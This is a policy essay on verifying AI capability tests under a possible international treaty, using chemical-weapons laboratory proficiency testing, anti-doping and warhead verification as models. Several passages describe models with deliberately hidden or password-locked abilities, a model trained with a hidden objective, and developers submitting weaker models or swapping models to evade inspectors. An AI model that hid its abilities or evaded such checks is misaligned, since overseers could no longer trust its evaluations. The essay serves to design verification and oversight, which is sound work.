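A summary may protect weapons knowledge and commercial secrets, but it also hides the testing body's mistakes. The three institutes that compared mathematics scores found their software problem by exchanging code and logs, which a summary would have left out. At a minimum, experts from the state whose model was tested and from one other state should be able to read the full records on site.

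The body would also need staff as skilled as the developers' own engineers, and it would handle the most dangerous version of every leading model. If it tested them all at its own facility, a thief could steal them all by breaking into one place. Testing at monitored sites in the host country is safer in this respect but makes the body more dependent on the host.

Politics is the larger obstacle, because Trump opposes global regulation of AI. China favours new international institutions and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But The Korea Times reports that an account affiliated with Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. The United States and China might accept a small body that observes tests and keeps records more readily than one that takes possession of their models.

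### Is the tested model the one in use?

All four arrangements can fail if a developer submits a weaker model than the one it uses. Even without any attempt to deceive, the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested had the same name but quite different abilities.

One way to tie a test to a model uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single number in the weights, the hash changes completely. The check would go like this:

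1. Before the test, the developer calculates the hash of the weights and lodges it with the treaty body.
2. The testers recalculate it from the file loaded on the test machine.
3. Inspectors later recalculate it on the machines where the model is in use, at times the developer cannot predict.
4. If the hashes differ, the developer has to explain why and may have to submit the new version.

The hash of a model's weights reveals nothing useful about them, so a rival can safely hold it. But the hash changes even when a developer makes a harmless correction or compresses the file to save memory, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask questions. The hash also doesn't cover the tools the model uses, which can affect its score as much as the weights do.

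Nor does finding the right file on a machine prove that the machine answers every request with it. Inspectors could pick past requests at random, run them again on the tested model and see whether the answers match. If a developer secretly sends a share *f* of requests to another model, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a developer sends 5% of requests to a different model, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching the switch with 59 checks. If it uses its stronger model for only one request in a thousand, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The formula assumes that the record of requests is complete and that inspectors can tell a real mismatch from small differences caused by rounding or randomness in the model's output. The checks can't detect a model in a data centre that the inspectors don't know about.

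In a paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verifying claims about AI: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Methods that other writers have proposed fit these categories fairly well.

Oversight, the most familiar approach, has people do the checking through inspections, interviews and records. METR's work at Anthropic shows that parts of it are possible now. The United Nations brief adds legal protection for whistleblowers, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict what their employers claim. This protection matters because an engineer who knows of a second, stronger model may be the only person who could reveal it.

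Mathematical proof can replace some of that trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues for replicable third-party tests and tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong says cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. This is clearly true for a hash, but proving that a very large model produced a particular answer is much harder, because such proofs have generally needed far more computation than producing the answer.

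Infrastructure-based methods use the chips and data centres. The United Nations brief describes hardware that would produce evidence of how developers and operators use it. A chip might, for instance, sign a record of the weights it had loaded, so inspectors would not have to watch the machine. The parties would still need to trust the chip's designer, which for China would often be an American company.

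*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that parties could verify many agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They could verify some with existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new equipment. According to the report, verifying rules on AI development and use in data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

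A little over a year later, much of that effort was still to come. amodo recounts in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical, mutually acceptable ones will take further research and testing. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on hashes, spot checks and people, and add hardware later.

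### Who is able to test at all

Most states that joined an AI treaty could not check a leading model themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the authority to design a test from control over the machines, money and model access needed to run it. They applied this distinction to the International Network's three joint exercises and produced 29 records by coding what each institute did in each exercise.

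The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU ran some in the third. The published records show no case of Kenya or Canada running a model.

In the third exercise, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own instruments. Canada had a role similar to Kenya's, which suggests that national wealth does not fully explain this division of work. The records don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to do more.

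Leaving countries out can make the results worse. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member, and Kenya had no control over the instruments that marked Kiswahili answers unreliably. The people best placed to notice these errors had the least power to fix them, though Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused the errors.

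Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects. African researchers had a high degree of independence in only two, one in Uganda and one in South Africa, and in both they controlled the design and the computing resources. Where they designed a test but did not control the resources, their independence was at most partial. This link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans to a study led from Barcelona that ran on a single consumer graphics card. Although the hardware was cheap, the African institutions did not design the study or analyse its results.

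A state needs more than a committee seat to check a finding. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Treaty members could start with open models, which involve fewer secrets, and later use accreditation to identify laboratories ready to test closed ones.

### Dividing the work

No single arrangement is good enough, but a treaty can divide the job so that each participant does what it does best.

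| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger the test | A compute threshold, the developer, or any party using a limited yearly quota of requests | No government can quietly decide not to look |
| Run the test | The home state's institute, at a site in its own country, with the developer's help | The weights stay at home and testers get the developer's best harness |
| Observe and repeat | Experts from a rival party and a third state, with the treaty body | Rivals see the evidence and can show that elicitation was weak |
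| Rule on the result | The treaty body, using the decision rule fixed in advance | Neither the developer nor its government judges its own case |

A party should not have to explain why it demands a test within its quota. Much of the American evidence in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile was secret, and a right to demand tests without giving reasons would let a government act on such evidence without publishing it. The quota would keep parties from harassing each other's companies with constant requests.

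The observers should choose some of the tasks shortly before the test, verify the hash and repeat a sample of the attempts with their own harness. They should also have Apollo's right to report what they were not allowed to see. If the host refuses the observers something the annex entitles them to, the treaty body should treat the model as untested and keep it covered, so that the host has a reason not to withhold it.

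The body's ruling should not require a political vote, because a council of two governments could deadlock whenever a finding hurt one of them. The body would apply a published rule to a recorded score. It could be fairly small because it would not have to build laboratories to match the developers'. A state that disputed the finding could ask for another test.

The hardest part for Washington and Beijing to accept is the visiting experts from the other side. If the two governments refuse, observers from a third country could run the first tests. Singapore is a possible choice because its institute has already run models in the joint exercises. But it did so as part of a network that excludes China, so Beijing might reasonably want a say in choosing the team.

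## Building a network of accredited laboratories

Singapore's institute, or any other, would first have to persuade the US and Chinese governments that it could test a leading model properly. Chemical weapons inspectors face the same problem with soil and blood samples. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, uses laboratories in countries that deeply distrust each other. It gives all the laboratories the same test and sends real samples only to those that keep passing.

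### How the OPCW qualifies laboratories

A laboratory that may receive real samples is called a designated laboratory. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists three conditions:

- It holds accreditation, usually under the standard ISO/IEC 17025, for analysing chemical warfare agents.
- It has taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests.
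- Its last three grades are three As, or two As and a B.

In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries. The United States, Russia and China had two each, and Iran had one. Many belong to armed forces or defence ministries, so a designated laboratory is skilled but not necessarily independent of its government.

The latest round of the proficiency test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals for the participants to identify, and a Spanish laboratory helped check the participants' reports. The participants had two weeks to comment on the preliminary results before the OPCW (2026) published each laboratory's name and grade. Laboratories can earn an A for preparing samples or checking reports, which spreads the work of running the test.

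The table compares that round with the previous one, which the OPCW (2025) ran from April to August 2025. It leaves out the laboratories that helped run the tests.

| Grade | Meaning | April–August 2025 | October 2025–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All seven chemicals, with enough supporting data | 2 | 12 |
| B | Six of the seven | 2 | 8 |
| C | More found than missed | 8 | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half found | 3 | 2 |
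| F | A chemical reported that was not there, or a late report | 2 | 0 |

The first of these rounds was probably harder. At least 11 of the 16 laboratories that reported on time missed the same chemical. Different laboratories took part in each round, so the grades don't show how much harder it was.

Laboratories also lose marks for poor evidence. In the later round, seven of the eight laboratories that got a B had named all seven chemicals but lacked enough data for one of them. Hungary's laboratory also named all seven but lacked enough data for any of them, and got a D.

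The grading is harshest on false positives. In the 2025 test, Algeria's laboratory correctly identified six chemicals but received an F because it also reported one that the OPCW classed as a false positive. It had only recently become Africa's designated laboratory, and by March 2026 it was no longer on the list, presumably because of that grade. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* explains that false positives undermine the credibility of the results and have far-reaching political implications. A mistaken report could lead to a government being falsely accused of making a banned weapon.

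After a laboratory fails a test, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. The laboratory must explain the error and what it has done about it before it can enter the next test. Four of the 29 laboratories were suspended in March 2026. In the OPCW table of grades, exactly four laboratories fall short of the rule on grades, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The Polish laboratory had two As followed by a C. A C counts against a laboratory until three newer grades replace it, which takes about a year and a half at two tests a year.

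### What happens to a real sample

OPCW inspectors split a real sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two for analysis on site and keep five in case they need outside laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. According to the OPCW's web guide *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation does not disclose which laboratories work on which case.

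*Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, describes a set of three unmarked containers holding the real sample, a blank and a control, so laboratories don't know which one holds the real sample. The OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) say that OPCW staff add chemicals to the controls and check whether the laboratory finds them. If the laboratory's work on real samples is good enough and at least as demanding as a proficiency test, it can receive an A in the next test.

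A control sample can cause political trouble if its use becomes public. In April 2018 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found signs of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in samples from the Salisbury poisoning in England. The OPCW replied that the substance, a precursor of BZ, came from a control sample that its own laboratory had prepared. It could use its records to answer the claim, but only after the claim had made headlines.

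### The two general standards

The OPCW could base much of its system on two existing international standards. One of them, ISO/IEC 17025, requires laboratories to work impartially, employ competent staff, validate their methods, estimate the uncertainty in their results and keep records that let somebody else follow the work. An accreditation body sends assessors to check this for each type of test a laboratory wants to offer, so accreditation for testing drinking water does not cover testing for nerve agents.

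ISO/IEC 17043 applies to organisations that run proficiency tests, and the Dutch accreditation council has accredited the OPCW's own laboratory under it. Laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 must enter a proficiency test if a suitable one exists, according to Fera, a British organisation that runs such tests for food laboratories.

*Proficiency tests and interlaboratory comparisons*, from the Finnish Environment Institute (Syke), distinguishes interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories receive the same samples, from proficiency tests, in which the organisers also judge performance against criteria they set in advance. The joint exercises between AI institutes compared methods, so no institute could fail them.

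Accreditors would need a written method to check AI laboratories against. The automated-testing guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science provides part of one. It tells evaluators to check automated marking against human judgements, and to record what they changed while refining a test, why they changed it and how the results changed. An assessor could inspect those records. For agent tests and uplift studies, the guide refers evaluators to other publications, such as, respectively, METR's example protocol and suggestions from RAND, an American research organisation. Accreditors could use these as a starting point for their requirements.

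### What anti-doping laboratories add

An athlete can lose a medal and several years of competition because of a laboratory report. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) therefore accredits laboratories itself, in addition to their ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, and tests them regularly. Three of its practices would be useful in an AI treaty.

The first is the decision limit, the reading above which a laboratory reports a violation. For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine and the decision limit is 1,200. The gap between them, called a guard band, favours the athlete. A weapons treaty should place its guard band below the threshold, but it could likewise publish both numbers.

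WADA also sends some samples double-blind, which means that they look like samples from ordinary athletes and the laboratory doesn't know it is being tested. This checks the laboratory's everyday work, whereas a laboratory can give an announced test to its best staff.

The third practice is keeping a second sample to check the first. Officials divide the athlete's urine between two sealed bottles, A and B. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can have the B sample analysed and can attend or send a representative. If B does not confirm A, the case based on that result fails. The same laboratory normally analyses both bottles, so the second analysis can reveal a mix-up or contamination but will probably repeat any error in the method. The OPCW's use of two laboratories protects better against a faulty method. An AI treaty could combine the two approaches by requiring testing by a second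 laboratory and letting the developer watch.

### Moving the design to AI

The counterpart of a prepared chemical sample would be a reference model, a model whose abilities its makers know because they deliberately trained them in. A treaty body could use such models as follows:

1. **Build them.** Technicians take an openly available model and train copies of it on chosen tasks. They train some copies to hide the ability and leave others without it as controls.
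2. **Measure them.** Several experienced laboratories agree on a reference score for each model before the exam, with full knowledge of how the technicians made it.
3. **Send them out.** Every laboratory gets exactly the same weights and a deadline. It does not know how many of the models have the ability.
4. **Grade the reports.** The body checks the score, the verdict and the records, using criteria it published beforehand.
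5. **Designate laboratories by ability.** A laboratory that passes on hacking gains no right to judge biological tasks.
6. **Add controls to real tests.** The laboratory tests the developer's model and a reference model through identical connections, without labels. If it misses the known ability in the reference model, its finding that the real model is below the threshold does not count.

The last step is the most valuable because it checks the laboratory on the same day and with the same methods as the real test. However, a reference model built from a weaker open model may be easy to recognise. To make it harder to spot, the technicians could match its speed and style to those of the model being tested, or use an earlier version of the developer's own model instead.

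Researchers can already hide an ability in a model. In 2024 a group that included researchers at Redwood Research trained "password-locked" models, which did badly at a task unless the prompt contained the password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the full ability without the password. Testing laboratories on a reference model of this kind would therefore distinguish those that only try different prompts from those that carry out the further training an elicitation standard would require.

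In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise similar to a proficiency test. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model from outside, did not. The exercise concerned the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, and it was far too small to give pass rates, but it showed that organisers can set such a test and that a team's access to the model affects its result.

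Instead of a weapons ability, the reference models could have a harmless one that takes similar effort to draw out. Likewise, none of the seven chemicals in the latest OPCW test was a nerve agent or mustard gas, although several were related to them.

### A worked round with five laboratories

Suppose a treaty covers any model that scores at least 40% on a set of hacking tasks. Five laboratories receive three reference models. Model 1's hacking ability is evident, and its reference score is 62%. Model 2's is hidden, so it scores about 10% in a simple test and 58% after proper elicitation. Model 3 is the control, with a reference score of 8%.

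Proficiency tests commonly express a laboratory's error as

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

where *x* is the laboratory's score, *X* the reference score and *σ* the scatter that the organisers consider acceptable. They usually treat a *z* beyond 3 in either direction as a failure. With *σ* set at 5 points, a laboratory must come within 15 points of the reference score.

A laboratory's work on a model passes if its score is within the allowed margin, its verdict is right and its records let others repeat the result. The laboratory gets an A if its work on all three models passes, and a B if the only fault is in the records for one model. A wrong score or verdict on one model earns a C, and errors on two or more models earn a D.

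| Laboratory | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 57% | 9% | Sound results and full records | A |
| 2 | 60% | 12% | 8% | Tried prompts on Model 2 but no further training | C |
| 3 | 59% | 55% | 7% | Lost the settings it used for Model 2 | B |
| 4 | 63% | 59% | 44% | Trained Model 3 on answers to the test tasks | C |
| 5 | 45% | 11% | 8% | Used a weak harness throughout | D |

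Laboratory 5 reached the right verdict on Model 1 but scored it 17 points too low (*z* = −3.4). Without the reference score, nobody would have noticed the error, and the laboratory might have cleared a slightly weaker model that should have been covered.

Further training is meant to bring out an ability that a model already has, but training on enough answers can teach it a new one. Laboratory 4's high score on the control shows that it made this mistake, so its good result for Model 2 is also in doubt.

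Laboratory 2 missed the hidden ability, so it gets a C. If its previous two grades were As, it could not test real models for at least a year and a half under the OPCW's rule. It would also have to explain the failure before the next round. The treaty body should reopen any earlier finding in which the laboratory used the same method to put a model below the threshold, because it may have missed hidden abilities in those models too.

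This scheme penalizes a missed ability and a false finding equally, while the OPCW penalizes false findings more. Equal penalties are reasonable if a second laboratory has to reproduce any high score before it counts, because that would catch most false findings, whereas a missed ability produces no high score to check. The scheme must still penalize false findings, or a laboratory could pass by declaring every model dangerous.

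Three models are too few to test a laboratory reliably. If each of three successive rounds includes one model with hidden abilities, a laboratory that finds such abilities 70% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7³) of finding them in all three rounds. If each round instead had four such models and laboratories were allowed to miss one of the twelve, that laboratory's chance of passing would fall to about 9%, while a laboratory that finds hidden abilities 95% of the time would have an 88% chance.

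### Where the comparison is weak

Unlike the presence of a chemical in a sample, a model's ability is a matter of degree, and how much of it a laboratory finds depends on effort. Anti-doping laboratories already handle degrees, since salbutamol is permitted at low concentrations but not at high ones. Effort is harder to account for, because a skilled laboratory might get more out of a reference model than its makers did, even though they know what they trained into it. If the laboratory's result can be repeated, and the same method does not raise the control's score, the treaty body should raise the reference score to match and give the laboratory full marks. The reference score is then the best valid result so far, and a laboratory can fail for scoring well below it but not for exceeding it by a valid method.

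A deliberately hidden ability may also differ from the ones that testers miss in practice. A password lock could be easier to undo than a real model's refusal to cooperate, or it may not resemble a task that needs an unusual tool. The organisers could add older models whose abilities researchers found only after somebody built a better harness, such as GPT-4o with its hacking skill. Laboratories may have read about those cases, so the tasks would need changing. Even then, a pass would show only that a laboratory can find the kinds of ability in the exam.

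Reference models go out of date quickly. Chemical samples pose a similar problem because they degrade, and Timperley and Forman, writing with the OPCW's scientific advisers, tabulated what the main chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists break down into. A model's weights don't decay, but a laboratory that can test last year's model may not know how to run this year's with the right tools or enough computing time. The AI treaty body would have to build new reference models for every round from the strongest open models available, which is feasible because further training costs far less than training a model from scratch. The exam would still lag behind the best closed models unless developers lent the treaty body some of them.

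The treaty body would also need to move faster than the OPCW, which organised seven exercises and a trial test on biological toxins between 2016 and 2024. The OPCW (2026) describes a later test, on ricin, as only the second trial and a step towards an official one. AI models would change many times in such a period. The treaty body would do better to start with hacking, where software can do much of the marking, and to use provisional grades for the first few rounds.

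Few laboratories have enough computers or access to closed models, and many countries have neither. But the exam costs less than these shortages suggest. Running AISI's main hacking suite on three models, with 59 attempts at each task, would cost about $126,000 at the prices AISI has paid. Two rounds a year would cost a laboratory roughly $250,000, excluding staff and further training. That is around 2% of the budget press reports give for the American centre. The treaty body could supply computing time to poorer countries.

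The OPCW also helps new laboratories prepare to join its network. They can start with a simpler competency test, exchange staff with an experienced partner and enter an official round as trial participants. Trial participants are not graded, so they can learn how well they perform without failing publicly. In the latest round, Kenya's trial laboratory reported four chemicals and properly supported three, while Tanzania's reported six and supported none.

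Passing the exam would not oblige any developer to give a laboratory access to its closed models. The agreement would have to grant that right to designated laboratories. Governments might accept this more easily if they knew that every visiting laboratory had passed the same exam as their own laboratories.

### First steps in law and practice

Lawmakers have started with auditors rather than laboratories. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors, and Illinois' SB 315 for mandatory audits from 2028. A registry helps the public find out who the auditors are, but registration doesn't show that an auditor can uncover a model's hidden abilities. Mandatory audits create the paying customers the field needs, but may also attract firms that are better at reviewing paperwork than at testing models.

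ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. These certifiers examine how a company runs its processes, which they can do well without measuring what any of its models can do.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, deals more directly with testing. Adan and colleagues describe it as a way to judge whether a particular evaluation had enough access, resources and freedom of analysis, and whether its methods were transparent. Under the standard, evaluators should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internal workings. A treaty could make these criteria conditions for a valid test. But an evaluator with full access and freedom can still miss an ability, so AEF-1 would supplement a proficiency test rather than replace it.

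The International Network could run the first such test without a treaty or new legislation. It would need to add a few reference models to its next joint exercise and publish the pass mark beforehand. Since the models would be built from open weights, it could send the same set to laboratories in China.

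## Testing with classified or dangerous material

The tests that would best show whether a model helps with weapons contain knowledge that no state will share. A government asked to restrict its leading company because of such a test will want to read the questions. The other side would have to either withhold them, leaving the government to take a foreign verdict on trust, or share them and spread the weapons knowledge that the treaty is meant to contain.

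### Three reasons for secrecy

A set of test questions and answers good enough to show that a model can help someone make a weapon could itself help someone make one. Testers therefore have to keep it from the public indefinitely, even though a rival state's weapons scientists may already know everything in it.

Other questions reveal what their author knows. A rival who reads a question about an obscure obstacle in weapon design learns that somebody has met that obstacle. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from hacking, where estimating the danger to a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. The paper also warns that a rival could use shared elicitation techniques to improve its own models.

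Developers who have seen the test questions can also train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. To prevent this, testers need to hide the questions only from developers, and only while the questions are in use.

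A precaution against one of these problems may do nothing about another. If a rival's cleared experts read a hazardous test, the public is hardly less safe, but the experts learn what the test's author knows. Writing new questions for every round stops models from relying on memorised answers, but the new questions are just as hazardous.

Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge also faces a legal obstacle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear-armed states it recognises from helping any other state make a nuclear weapon, so the United States or China could not simply give its test questions on nuclear weapons to an international body with staff from Brazil or Japan.

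### What governments do now

The United States keeps its secret testing within its own government. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI now convenes. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the defence and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health, and the energy department with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce lets weapons experts and model testers work together while answering to the same government.

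Developers sometimes get a less sensitive version of classified knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has worked with Anthropic on a tool that flags when a model gives out nuclear knowledge that someone could misuse, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool*. Anthropic has said that the agency supplied a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let its engineers read it. The tool filters conversations and does not measure capability, but a state could similarly turn classified knowledge into a less sensitive capability test.

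Biology and chemistry tests vary in how much of their content is public. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety and its partners released WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. They removed material they judged too sensitive, so the test measures knowledge close to the dangerous kind. SecureBio keeps its 322-question virology test out of public circulation, which allows harder questions but prevents outsiders from checking them.

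UK AISI lists what evaluators should share among the International Network's open questions, because openness about methods can help others reproduce a dangerous ability. Canada's contribution, *What information should AI evaluators share?* by its industry ministry, ISED, suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. If a dataset is too hazardous to publish, evaluators should describe how they made and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. ISED names the Network's members as trusted recipients, but treaty negotiators would also have to decide what to show China.

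The US government has become more secretive about AI testing. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

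The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, though it acknowledges that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret. Early knowledge of a model's hacking skill could help American attackers as well as defenders. If that is right, the test results are also intelligence, and a government may hesitate to report even a score.

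### Tests that the parties can show each other

The specimen clause for biological weapons avoids much of the problem by using harmless laboratory tasks, most of which the parties could describe openly. But the parties must still trust that these tasks are good proxies for dangerous ones, and the experts best able to judge this are not allowed to explain their reasoning.

A treaty could have each state's weapons experts examine the proposed tasks in private and report only whether they accept them. If American and Chinese experts both accept a task, the parties have some evidence that it is a good proxy, and neither side has to explain why. A refusal would reveal a little, since it would suggest that the task either misses something important or comes too close to it.

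The parties could also write tests together. Bucknall and colleagues think that jointly developing question sets carries limited risk. They worry more about joint testing, in which visitors may get privileged access to models and equipment. When the parties write a test together, each can see that the other hasn't slipped in questions to embarrass it. But the test can cover only what both sides are willing to discuss, and both governments will know every question, including any that their own developers would like to see in advance.

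Hacking tests can avoid this problem. Experts from both sides could write a program that builds a new simulated network for each test, with different weaknesses in different places. Everyone could inspect the program, but nobody would know the network until the test began. The contents list of *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the principle as "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content". This approach would work less well for biology, where experts cannot generate a new hard problem by running a program.

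### Sealed tests and fingerprints

For nuclear weapons in particular, each state might insist on its own sealed test. Its experts would write the questions, run them on the model and report only pass or fail. This would protect the questions very well, but the other parties would have to trust the state completely, because it could have asked easy questions, marked the answers unfairly or never run the test.

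A treaty body could check a sealed test with models whose abilities it already knows, much as it would check a laboratory with known samples. Suppose it sends a state ten unlabelled models and says that five have the relevant ability. Guessing would sort all ten correctly one time in 252. The body wouldn't need to teach a model about weapons. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and their British colleagues trained small models with and without hazardous biology text, and pairs like these differ in the right kind of knowledge. A good result would show that the sealed test can detect this knowledge, but not that the state would use the test honestly on its own best model. To check that as well, the unlabelled models would have to be mixed in with the state's model.

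A pass or fail result can also reveal what is in the test. A developer could submit ten versions of a model, each trained on a different topic, and learn from the results which topics the test covers. The treaty should therefore limit how many versions a developer can submit.

To stop a state from changing its test after seeing how a model performs, the treaty could require it to publish a fingerprint of the test beforehand. This would use the same kind of cryptographic hash that inspectors could use to identify a model's weights:

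*c* = *H*(*T*, *r*)

Here *T* is the whole test, including the marking guide and pass mark, *r* is a long random number that the state keeps secret, *H* is the hash function and *c* is the fingerprint. Without *r*, a rival could guess a question and use the fingerprint to check the guess. After the test, the state would show *T* and *r* to an agreed referee, who would recalculate *c* and compare it with the published fingerprint.

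If even a referee is not allowed to see the whole test, the state could publish a separate fingerprint for each question and then reveal a random sample of the questions. If a tenth of the questions were unfair, a sample of 29 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The state would have to replace the revealed questions, and it could not use this method for questions that no foreigner is ever allowed to read.

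A fingerprint proves only that the test stayed the same, not that it is a good test. A state could publish fingerprints for twenty different tests, run them all and reveal only the one with the most convenient result. The treaty body should therefore accept only one fingerprint for each planned test and record the result, whatever it is.

None of this lets a state run its secret test on a rival's closed model, because the state would have to send the questions to machines that the rival controls.

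### What warhead inspectors tried

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. A state that dismantles warheads under a treaty wants credit for them, and the other side wants to know that each container holds a real warhead. A full radiation measurement could be good evidence, but it could also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a red or green light.

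One way to verify a warhead is to check for attributes that any such weapon should have. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative, which developed ways to confirm that a container held plutonium, that the plutonium was suitable for weapons and that there was more than an agreed amount of it. In August 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that checked six attributes of a real weapon component. The initiative ended in 2002 without leading to inspections. Britain and Norway later built a simpler information barrier together, but no arms control treaty has used one to confirm that a warhead is real.

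Another method compares an object with a reference warhead. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this without ever recording the secret. Inspectors would send neutrons through the object and count those that reach each of many detectors. Before the measurement, the host would secretly load each detector with a starting count of

*N* − *nᵢ*

where *nᵢ* is the count that a real warhead would add at detector *i* and *N* is a total known to everyone. A real warhead brings every detector to about *N*, so the inspectors see the same number everywhere and learn nothing about the design. If *N* is 1,000 and a real warhead would add 300 at one detector, the host loads it with 700. A fake that adds 450 brings it to 1,150.

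A host with a fake warhead could load the detectors so that the fake passes. The inspectors therefore choose at random which set of loaded detectors to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the object they are checking. The host has a 50% chance of guessing right each time, so its chance of cheating undetected through all five rounds is about 3%. A team later showed that the physical measurement works on patterns of metal cubes, but those conditions are very different from inspecting a warhead in a military facility.

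In both methods, the two sides have to trust the same equipment. The host worries that the equipment secretly records the design, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. One remedy is to build several identical devices. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take another home to dismantle.

Attribute checks resemble a capability threshold, since both depend on whether a hidden quantity exceeds an agreed level, but the incentives are opposite. A host wants the device to find a warhead, so it gains nothing if the device is broken. A developer usually wants the test to find no dangerous ability, which is also the result a broken test would give. An information barrier for AI therefore needs a control in every test, like the reference models used to check laboratories.

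### Running the test inside protected hardware

When an outside laboratory tests a closed model through the developer's servers, the developer can read the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. The closest thing to an information barrier for AI is a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its owner cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe a test in an enclave:

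1. One party starts the machine. Both parties ask it for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running and compare this with the software they expect.
2. The developer uploads its model and the tester uploads its questions, each through an encrypted connection.
3. Each party reviews the other's code. It may find parts blacked out to protect trade secrets, but the machine confirms that these parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
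4. Once both parties approve, the machine runs the test.
5. It releases the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the keys to its memory.

If everything works, this proves that the approved test ran on the uploaded model and that neither side saw the other's secret. The parties still have to trust the chip maker, which vouches for the signature, and trust that it will not collude with the machine's operator.

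*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google had tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models. AVERI, an American research institute, used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons on weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. Singapore's institute used its own prompts. The pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute, which used an old open model, GPT-2, and five rows of public biology data.

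*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, says Google could not see the prompts or the answers. That depended heavily on trusting Google, which owned the model and the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave's signature. AVERI accepted that parts of the model's code were proprietary and could not be inspected. Its staff also read and marked the answers themselves, so the enclave released much more than a score. In a weapons test the answers could be the most dangerous part, so a treaty would need to require that they be marked inside the enclave.

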